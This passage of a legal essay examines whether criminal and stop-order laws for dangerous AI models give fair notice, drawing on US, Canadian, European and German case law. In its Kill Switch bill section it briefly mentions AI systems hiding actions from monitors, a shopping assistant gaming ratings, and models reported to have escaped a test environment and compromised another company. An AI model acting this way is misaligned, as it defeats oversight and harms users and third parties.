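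If the limit itself must remain secret, the government could disclose it to selected developers under a confidentiality agreement. Actual notice can substitute for publication in the *Federal Register*, but only for those who receive it. It would be unfair to punish a university for exceeding a limit that the government had refused to show it because none of its staff had security clearance.

*United States v. Pulungan* (2009) shows how courts may react to an unpublished agency decision. Doli Pulungan tried to send 100 riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. The export rules covered scopes "manufactured to military specifications", and the State Department had decided this model qualified but had not published the decision. On appeal, Judge Frank Easterbrook compared keeping such a ruling in a drawer until trial to a tactic "usually associated with totalitarian régimes". The federal appeals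 court reversed Pulungan's conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew he needed a licence.

A defendant also needs to be able to challenge a secret test at trial. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge replace secret evidence with a summary if the summary leaves the defendant substantially as able to make a defence as the evidence itself would. In an AI case, the dispute might depend on whether one exact question was fair or whether one exact answer would have worked. A summary might not be enough, and the judge could dismiss the charge if the government still refused to disclose the evidence.

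### What survived in *Wu*

Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran a business that shipped American electronic parts to China. Prosecutors charged them with exporting some parts without the licences required for military or sensitive goods. The State Department's list of military items described many parts by their design or purpose rather than by name. The defendants argued that the rules were too vague for them to know which parts needed a licence.

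In *United States v. Wu* (2013), the federal appeals court for New England rejected the vagueness challenge. The export rules were complicated, but they governed a specialised trade, and the statute punished only wilful violations. Exporters who were unsure whether an item was on the list could ask the State Department. The court did not think the government had to name every part in advance.

The court nevertheless set aside two convictions for exporting phase shifters, components used in equipment such as radar. The State Department determined after the shipments that these parts were on its list. The trial judge treated that determination as binding in the jury instructions, so jurors could not decide whether the published description covered the parts. The appeals court held that this question was part of the crime and belonged to the jury. It upheld the other convictions.

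An AI law could survive for similar reasons if it described dangerous abilities in technical terms and required a wilful violation. But if the regulator tested a model after its release and found a banned ability, *Wu* suggests that prosecutors could use the result only as evidence. The jury would have to be free to decide that the test was flawed or that the ability did not match the published description.

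The regulator could still ban a class of models for the future, as the attorney general did with drugs in *Touby*. But it should not be able to decide conclusively after a release that a particular model belonged to the class.

### Asking before release

The option to ask the State Department helped the government in *Wu*, and an AI regulator could offer a similar service. Under the law against bribing foreign officials, a company can already describe a planned transaction to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would prosecute. The department has 30 days to answer once it has the information it needs, and a favourable opinion creates a rebuttable presumption that the conduct is lawful.

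For a frontier model, the developer would submit its test results and planned safeguards. The regulator's answer should apply only to that version and method of release, since removing a safeguard or adding new tools could change the danger. If later evidence showed the model was more dangerous than expected, the regulator could withdraw its approval from then on, but punishing the developer for the earlier release would be much harder to defend.

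The Supreme Court has protected defendants whom officials misled, even when the officials had issued no formal ruling. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), prosecutors charged a company with dumping industrial waste into a river. The company said the Army Corps of Engineers had long interpreted the law to cover only waste that obstructed navigation. The Court held that the company should have a chance to prove that this interpretation had misled it.

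Advance rulings do less to cure vagueness if the regulator can refuse to answer. A developer with a difficult case may wait months, then have to choose between abandoning a release and risking prison. A deadline would help, but automatic approval after 30 days could let a dangerous model through because the regulator was short of staff. For a felony, the law could instead let the developer take an unanswered question to a court before releasing the model.

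### Orders to stop

A stop order gives more precise notice than a general rule because an official tells a particular company what to stop doing. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do so. The bill generally covers systems that used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

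The bill provides for civil penalties but no prison term. The Secretary could impose penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions, including a stop order. The attorney general could also seek a court order, and knowingly disobeying that order could lead to prosecution for criminal contempt.

Some of the incidents that would allow an order are specific, such as unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Others have no minimum harm, such as an AI system concealing an action from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A shopping assistant that ignored a user's budget to obtain a higher customer rating might count as pursuing an unintended goal. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, so a total shutdown would be hard to justify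 in that case, but the Secretary would still have wide discretion over which companies to investigate.

The exception for structured testing is also uncertain. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026), the sponsors introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two models had escaped a test environment and compromised systems at another company. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", but its definition of one form of testing requires a controlled environment. A court would probably decide that the exception ended when the models escaped, though the text should make this explicit.

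Anthropic proposed a different procedure in a draft bill that leaked in October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

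Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That is a serious imbalance, although a judge who found an imminent risk of mass death would almost certainly have considered the potential victims.

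Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the company said the draft represented the proposals in its June framework. The framework's enforcement provisions are civil. They include fines for releasing models with inadequately controlled risks, and penalties for failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. Anthropic suggested that the penalties for these failures should increase with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. Under the October draft, a federal court would issue any blocking order, so a developer that knowingly defied one could face criminal contempt even if the bill created no new offence.

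Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, compared the proposed power to emergency court orders against workplace dangers. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that a judge can issue a temporary workplace order without first hearing from the employer. He argued that officials should be able to stop a dangerous model immediately and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible.

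The two proposals therefore give developers the same basic notice but differ in who bears the risk of a mistake. The Kill Switch bill may require a company to withdraw a safe model while it contests the order, whereas the October draft could leave a dangerous model available while the government prepares its case. Anthropic also considered a compromise in its framework, in which an emergency restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

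### Export controls as a stop order

The federal government has already restricted an AI model without a dedicated AI law. In June 2026, Commerce Department export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that the restrictions on one of the models, Fable, effectively forced the company to withdraw it from the public altogether, and called the result "a de facto licensing regime".

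A person who wilfully violates export controls under the Export Control Reform Act can face up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also tell an individual company that a particular export needs a licence, as it did with advanced Nvidia chips in 2022. A company that receives clear written instructions and wilfully ignores them cannot plausibly claim that it had no notice.

But the government can issue clear instructions without a good reason. Frazier (2026) criticised the June decision to block foreign nationals as an exercise of arbitrary power. This criticism concerns the other half of the vagueness test, the bar on arbitrary enforcement. If officials have no meaningful standard for deciding which model to restrict, they can single out a company they dislike and then prosecute it for disobeying a clear order.

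Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's October draft would bar other agencies and officials from suspending a model, while Cimino said it would leave export controls in place. Congress would need to reconcile these statements in the text. Otherwise, a court might deny Commerce's request to block a model, Commerce might then restrict the model under export law, and the developer would not know which decision to follow.

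### Challenging an order

People cannot always wait until their criminal trial to argue that an order was invalid. In 1963, a court in Birmingham, Alabama, ordered civil rights leaders not to march without a permit. They marched anyway, and eight ministers, including Martin Luther King Jr., received five days in jail and $50 fines for contempt. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions because the ministers had not first tried to have the order lifted. Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham*, the Court held that the permit ordinance that the order enforced gave officials too much discretion.

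The marchers knew exactly what the court had forbidden, but the ordinance behind the order was unconstitutional. An AI company could be in the same position if it received a stop order based on a vague risk standard. *Walker* left room for an exception if an order is transparently invalid or the courts frustrate attempts to challenge it. A company would be unwise to rely on that exception, because its executives could be jailed if it didn't apply.

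Congress can also send challenges to a separate court. The wartime price law in *Yakus* gave sellers 60 days to protest a price limit, with review in a special court. The Supreme Court held that the defendants could not contest the limit at their criminal trial because they had not used this procedure. Later, in *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court said that an administrative decision cannot establish part of a crime if the accused never had a meaningful chance of judicial review.

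Under the Kill Switch bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. The request to the Secretary would not suspend the order, and the bill does not provide for an automatic suspension while the court considers the case.

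If the company kept the model running for the seven days that reconsideration might take, it could owe $140 million. Over 60 days, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, more than twice the annual revenue at which the bill generally begins to cover a company. Most companies would obey before litigating. That may be right for a truly dangerous model, but it makes prompt access to a judge more important.

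A legislature that wanted a criminal penalty could use an offence like this invented one:

> Whoever knowingly continues to deploy a frontier model more than 24 hours after receiving a written stop order for it commits a felony, unless a court has suspended the order.

The order would need to identify the model, the versions and the uses it covers. An order to "shut down the model" could leave engineers unsure whether they may run it to investigate the incident, or whether older versions must also be shut down. The order should also state the evidence and the legal ground for the decision, and the company should be able to ask a judge to suspend it within the 24 hours. If no judge could hear the case in time, the defendant should be able to contest the order at trial.

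The offence would give much clearer notice than the model clause, but it would apply only after officials had discovered the danger. A company could release a model that it knew was dangerous and obey the order a week later without committing this crime. If it had published the weights, shutting down its own servers would not affect the copies on other people's computers.

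## The same problem in Canadian and European law

Courts in Canada and much of Europe tolerate vaguer criminal laws than American courts do. Canadian judges ask whether lawyers can argue sensibly about what a law means, and the European Court of Human Rights expects businesses to take legal advice. But Germany is stricter than the United States about letting a regulator decide what counts as a crime.

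### Enough guidance for a legal debate

Canadian prosecutors charged two pharmacists' associations, several drugstore companies and some individuals with conspiring to lessen competition "unduly" in Nova Scotia's retail pharmacy trade. The trial judge quashed the charges, partly because he found "unduly" too vague, but an appeal court restored them. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the offence in *R. v. Nova Scotia Pharmaceutical Society et al. (No. 2)* (1992), holding that a law is unconstitutionally vague only when it is too imprecise to provide "sufficient guidance for legal debate".

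Justice Charles Gonthier considered the American decisions and kept their two concerns, notice and arbitrary enforcement, but gave each a looser meaning. In his view, notice comes partly from shared values. People know that killing is wrong even if they have never read the complicated law of homicide. A law leaves too much to officials if it is so vague that a decision to prosecute leads automatically to a conviction. It is precise enough if it marks out an area in which people know they are taking a legal risk, even if they cannot predict the verdict.

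"Unduly" met this test because it meant a serious effect on competition, which judges could assess from the market's structure and the companies' behaviour. They also had decades of earlier cases to draw on. According to a later judgment quoted in Riverview Legal's *Void for Vagueness Doctrine (Charter)*, even a disputed term can survive if the legislature has adequately defined the area of risk and "the terms of the debate".

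The mental-state requirement gave the pharmacists only partial protection. Prosecutors had to prove that they intended to make the agreement and knew its terms. But the Supreme Court of Canada did not require proof that they knew the agreement's effect would be undue, only that a reasonable business person ought to have known. That standard is close to the one the US Supreme Court rejected for doctors in *Ruan*.

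A Canadian court would probably uphold the model clause, because lawyers could debate whether a risk was unreasonable given its probability, the available safeguards and the AI model's benefits, although they would have no earlier AI cases to rely on. But a law can survive this test and still work badly. The conspiracy offence had been hard to prosecute, and amendments that took effect in 2010 removed the word "unduly" and directly banned competitors from fixing prices, dividing markets or restricting output.

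Canada also gives regulators considerable power to define crimes. In *R. v. Hydro-Québec* (1997), prosecutors accused a power company of releasing PCBs in breach of an emergency order that limited releases to one gram a day. Ministers had set that limit under an environmental law with criminal penalties. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law by five votes to four. The dissenters thought it strange for the definition of a crime to depend entirely on the executive's discretion.

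The detailed draft for an AI regulator should therefore be valid in Canada, and the open draft might be too. Under either draft, the ban a company was charged with breaking would at least have been published.

### Canada's proposed AI offence

The Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) proposed a crime of making a dangerous AI system available. Under section 39, prosecutors would have had to prove four things:

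- The accused made an AI system available for use without lawful excuse.
- Its use was likely to cause an individual serious physical or psychological harm, or substantial damage to an individual's property.
- The accused knew this or was reckless about it.
- The use of the system actually caused such harm or damage.

The last element means that section 39 was not a risk-creation offence. However dangerous a system was, its developer would have committed no crime under this provision until it hurt someone. (A separate part of the section covered fraud.)

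An individual could have faced up to five years less a day in prison, one day short of the point at which Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees a jury trial. A company could have faced a fine of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

The requirement of actual harm would have given a jury a definite event to start from, but much of the rest of the wording was loose. The Library of Parliament noted in its summary that the bill did not define "serious harm". The bill defined "harm" only for the part about regulation, not for the part containing section 39. It also left "likely" and "lawful excuse" undefined.

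The word "likely" would have applied more easily to everyday products than to catastrophes. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of suffering serious psychological harm from it in a year. The company should expect about ten victims, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99 percent. If "an individual" means any user, serious harm is almost certain, and the company would have to rely on a lawful excuse. In the virus example, even the highest estimate is 1 in 100, so few people would call the disaster likely, and the executive might escape conviction under section 39 even if 100 people died.

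Other details would have excluded some large-scale dangers. The bill covered only systems that process data "related to human activities", which might leave out a biological design tool trained on protein sequences. Damage to a power company's equipment would not count as damage to an individual's property. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* said that a published model was not a complete AI system, so distributing one as open-source software would not trigger the regulatory duties for "making available for use". If courts read the same words the same way in section 39, a developer could publish a dangerous model's weights without committing that offence.

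The companion document was also inconsistent about the mental state required for the criminal offences. In one passage the Government of Canada said they covered only "knowing or intentional behaviour", but elsewhere it correctly included recklessness. Canadian courts treat people as reckless if they see a danger and take the chance anyway. They do not require the "gross deviation" from ordinary conduct that the Model Penal Code does. The document gave the example of a guilty developer who "did not take reasonable measures" to prevent the harm. The bill did not mention such measures, though a court might have treated taking them as a lawful excuse.

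Critics mostly objected that the bill left too much open. Sookman (2023), a Canadian technology lawyer, compared its regulatory part to a box of puzzle pieces with no picture on the lid, because future regulations would decide which systems counted as "high-impact". He also objected that this part's definition of harm set no minimum severity. That objection does not apply to section 39, which required serious harm or substantial damage.

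The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Parliament to limit criminal liability to intentional and egregious uses of AI for physical harm or serious fraud. This limit would have made the crime clearer, but it would also have protected a company that released a system it knew would probably injure people, as long as the company did not want them hurt. The Chamber also said that no other country had tried to include criminal liability in its AI legislation. A Microsoft witness gave a parliamentary committee a similar answer about other OECD countries, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

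Under the bill, breaking most regulator-written duties was an offence punishable by a fine but not by prison, and a company could defend itself by proving due diligence. A minister could also order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed "a serious risk of imminent harm", then file the order in the Federal Court to make it enforceable like a court order.

The bill died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, and none of the main Canadian proposals since then appears to revive section 39. The long title of Bill C-36, a privacy bill which the Parliament of Canada lists at second reading, does not mention an AI act. Bill C-34 would require chatbot services to interrupt certain conversations about suicide or violence, according to Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. Bill C-16 would make AI-generated intimate deepfakes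 a crime, according to CBA National's *Protecting Victims Act needs refinement*. That offence concerns what people do with AI, not whether a developer released an overly dangerous system.

### Legal advice as a form of notice

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, bars convicting anyone of something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights reads this to require clear definitions of crimes. The Court also forbids extending a criminal law by analogy, which gives defendants some of the protection of lenity.

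Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, visited a neighbour in Crete to discuss religion. Greek courts convicted him of proselytism, a crime that included trying to undermine someone's religious beliefs by taking advantage of their inexperience or naivety. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court held that the conviction violated his freedom of religion but not article 7. It reasoned that many laws must be somewhat vague to keep up with changing circumstances, and that published Greek decisions had settled what the proselytism law meant.

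*Cantoni v. France* (1996) made it harder for businesses to complain of vagueness. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold products such as vitamin C and antiseptics, and French courts convicted him of selling medicines that only pharmacists could sell. Lower courts had disagreed about which products counted as medicines. The European Court held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need a lawyer to understand it. This applies especially to people who run a business, because they are used to being cautious. The Court found that, with proper advice, Cantoni should have known that he "ran a real risk of prosecution".

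This is weak notice, because a lawyer can warn of a risk of prosecution under almost any vague law, and the vaguer the law, the easier that warning is to give. Cantoni's lawyer could at least have consulted a consistent line of decisions from France's highest criminal court, but a frontier developer's lawyer would have no similar decisions on "unreasonable risk".

The European Court sometimes finds a violation. In *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), Estonian courts had convicted a privatisation official of misusing his position and causing "significant damage". They had counted the danger to state assets as damage, even without an actual loss. The European Court found the Estonian courts' criteria too broad and vague for him to have foreseen the conviction.

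*Liivik* would help a developer convicted over a speculative danger, but the cases differ because Estonia's law referred to damage, while the model clause expressly punishes risk. The clause would probably satisfy article 7 in a clear case but might not in a disputed one. A regulator's ban would raise fewer problems. "Law" in article 7 includes regulations as well as statutes, so the European Court would mainly ask whether the developer could find and understand the ban.

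### Doctors and cooling towers in England

Sean Phillips developed an infection after a routine knee operation in Southampton in 2000. Two doctors, Amit Misra and Rajeev Srivastava, failed to recognise how ill he was, and he died. A jury convicted both of manslaughter by gross negligence. English juries in such cases had to decide whether the negligence was bad enough to be criminal. The doctors argued that this test was circular because it in effect told jurors to convict if they thought the conduct was a crime.

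In *R v Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales rejected the argument and held that the offence was certain enough under article 7. Lord Justice Judge explained that the jury decides whether the negligence was gross, not what the law is. If the negligence was gross, the law makes it criminal. A doctor can know in advance that grossly negligent treatment is manslaughter if it exposes a patient to a risk of death and the patient dies.

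That answers the charge of circularity but leaves unclear how bad a doctor's conduct must be to count as "gross". Still, the crime requires a death, and other doctors can testify about how a competent colleague would have treated the infection. The model clause does not require a death, and courts applying it would have no comparable testimony to rely on.

English law also punishes businesses for risk alone. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks to health or safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and breaching that duty is a crime. In a 1993 case, prosecutors said the Science Museum in London had failed to maintain its cooling towers properly, exposing people outside to a risk of legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal held that prosecutors did not have to prove the bacteria had reached anyone, because "risk" meant a possibility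 of danger.

Since 2009 this offence has carried up to two years in prison. The duty resembles the rule in *Boyce* more than the model clause, because it depends on whether the employer could practicably have done more, as the museum could have by treating its water better. English law nevertheless shows that a broad risk-creation offence for businesses can operate for decades.

An English court would be unlikely to reject the model clause. It could declare the clause incompatible with article 7, but it could not strike down an Act of Parliament. Parliament can also let a regulator define an offence, and judges would mainly check that the regulator had stayed within its powers.

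### Beef labels in Germany

Article 103(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows punishment only if a law defined the act as a crime beforehand. The Federal Constitutional Court interprets this to mean that people must be able to foresee what is punishable and that the legislature must make the basic decision about what to punish. Laws that carry heavier penalties must be more precise.

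Germany's parliament may still use general terms if judges can give them a firmer meaning. In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld the broad crime of breach of trust but overturned the convictions of bank managers who had approved risky loans. Lower courts had treated the danger of default as a financial loss without properly calculating how large the loss was. The Constitutional Court told judges to measure such losses by recognised business methods, with expert help if necessary.

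German judges sometimes set a numerical limit that a criminal statute lacks. The statute on driving while unfit gives no alcohol limit, but in 1990 the Federal Court of Justice set one at 0.11 percent, based on research into drivers' performance. Judges could not easily do the same for "unreasonable risk", because they have no comparable research and no accepted method of valuing a small chance of catastrophe. A court would therefore be more likely to find the model clause too vague in Germany than in Canada or England.

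Germany also has many statutes, which German lawyers call blanket criminal laws, that set a penalty but leave another text to describe the forbidden conduct. One set a penalty of up to a year in prison for breaking European Union rules on beef labelling, but only for breaches that a federal ministry had listed as punishable in a regulation. A Berlin court doubted that this was constitutional and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

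In September 2016 the Constitutional Court struck down the penalty because Parliament had set the sentence but let the ministry choose which breaches were crimes. The court held that a regulation may fill in details, but the statute itself must make clear what can lead to punishment. A clear list from the ministry was not enough, because the rule protects Parliament's responsibility for deciding what is a crime as well as the public's need for notice.

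The beef-labelling law would probably have survived the US intelligible-principle test, since American courts have accepted broader mandates. The open draft for an AI regulator would almost certainly fail in Germany, because a ban on any model the regulator finds "too dangerous" leaves the central decision to the regulator. The detailed draft has a better chance, but it still lets the regulator choose which capabilities to ban. It would be safer for the statute to name the banned capabilities, such as guiding a novice through making a virus, and let the regulator specify the tests.

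The Constitutional Court accepted a similar division of work in 2020, when it upheld penalties in Germany's food law. Ministry regulations again determined which breaches of European rules were punishable, but they could cover only conduct that corresponded to prohibitions described in the statute.

### Newer offences in Europe

The European Union's AI Act relies on large administrative fines and does not itself create crimes. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for making, possessing or supplying an AI tool "made or adapted" to create sexual images of children. The crime would be complete even if nobody produced an image. The offence gives better notice than the model clause because it depends on what the tool was built or altered to do. A general-purpose model that someone merely misuses would not normally qualify.

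Italy has come closer to a general offence of creating AI risk. Law 132 of September 2025 authorised the government to create crimes for failing to adopt or update security measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, public or individual safety, or national security, but nobody has to be hurt, and negligence can be enough. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's claim that Canada was alone is therefore out of date.

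Italy's parliament gave the government 12 months to write the offences in a decree with the force of a statute. Whether the offences give fair notice depends largely on how the decree describes the security measures. Developers would know what to do if it listed the required tests and access controls, but a duty to take "adequate" measures would raise the same dispute as the word "unreasonable".
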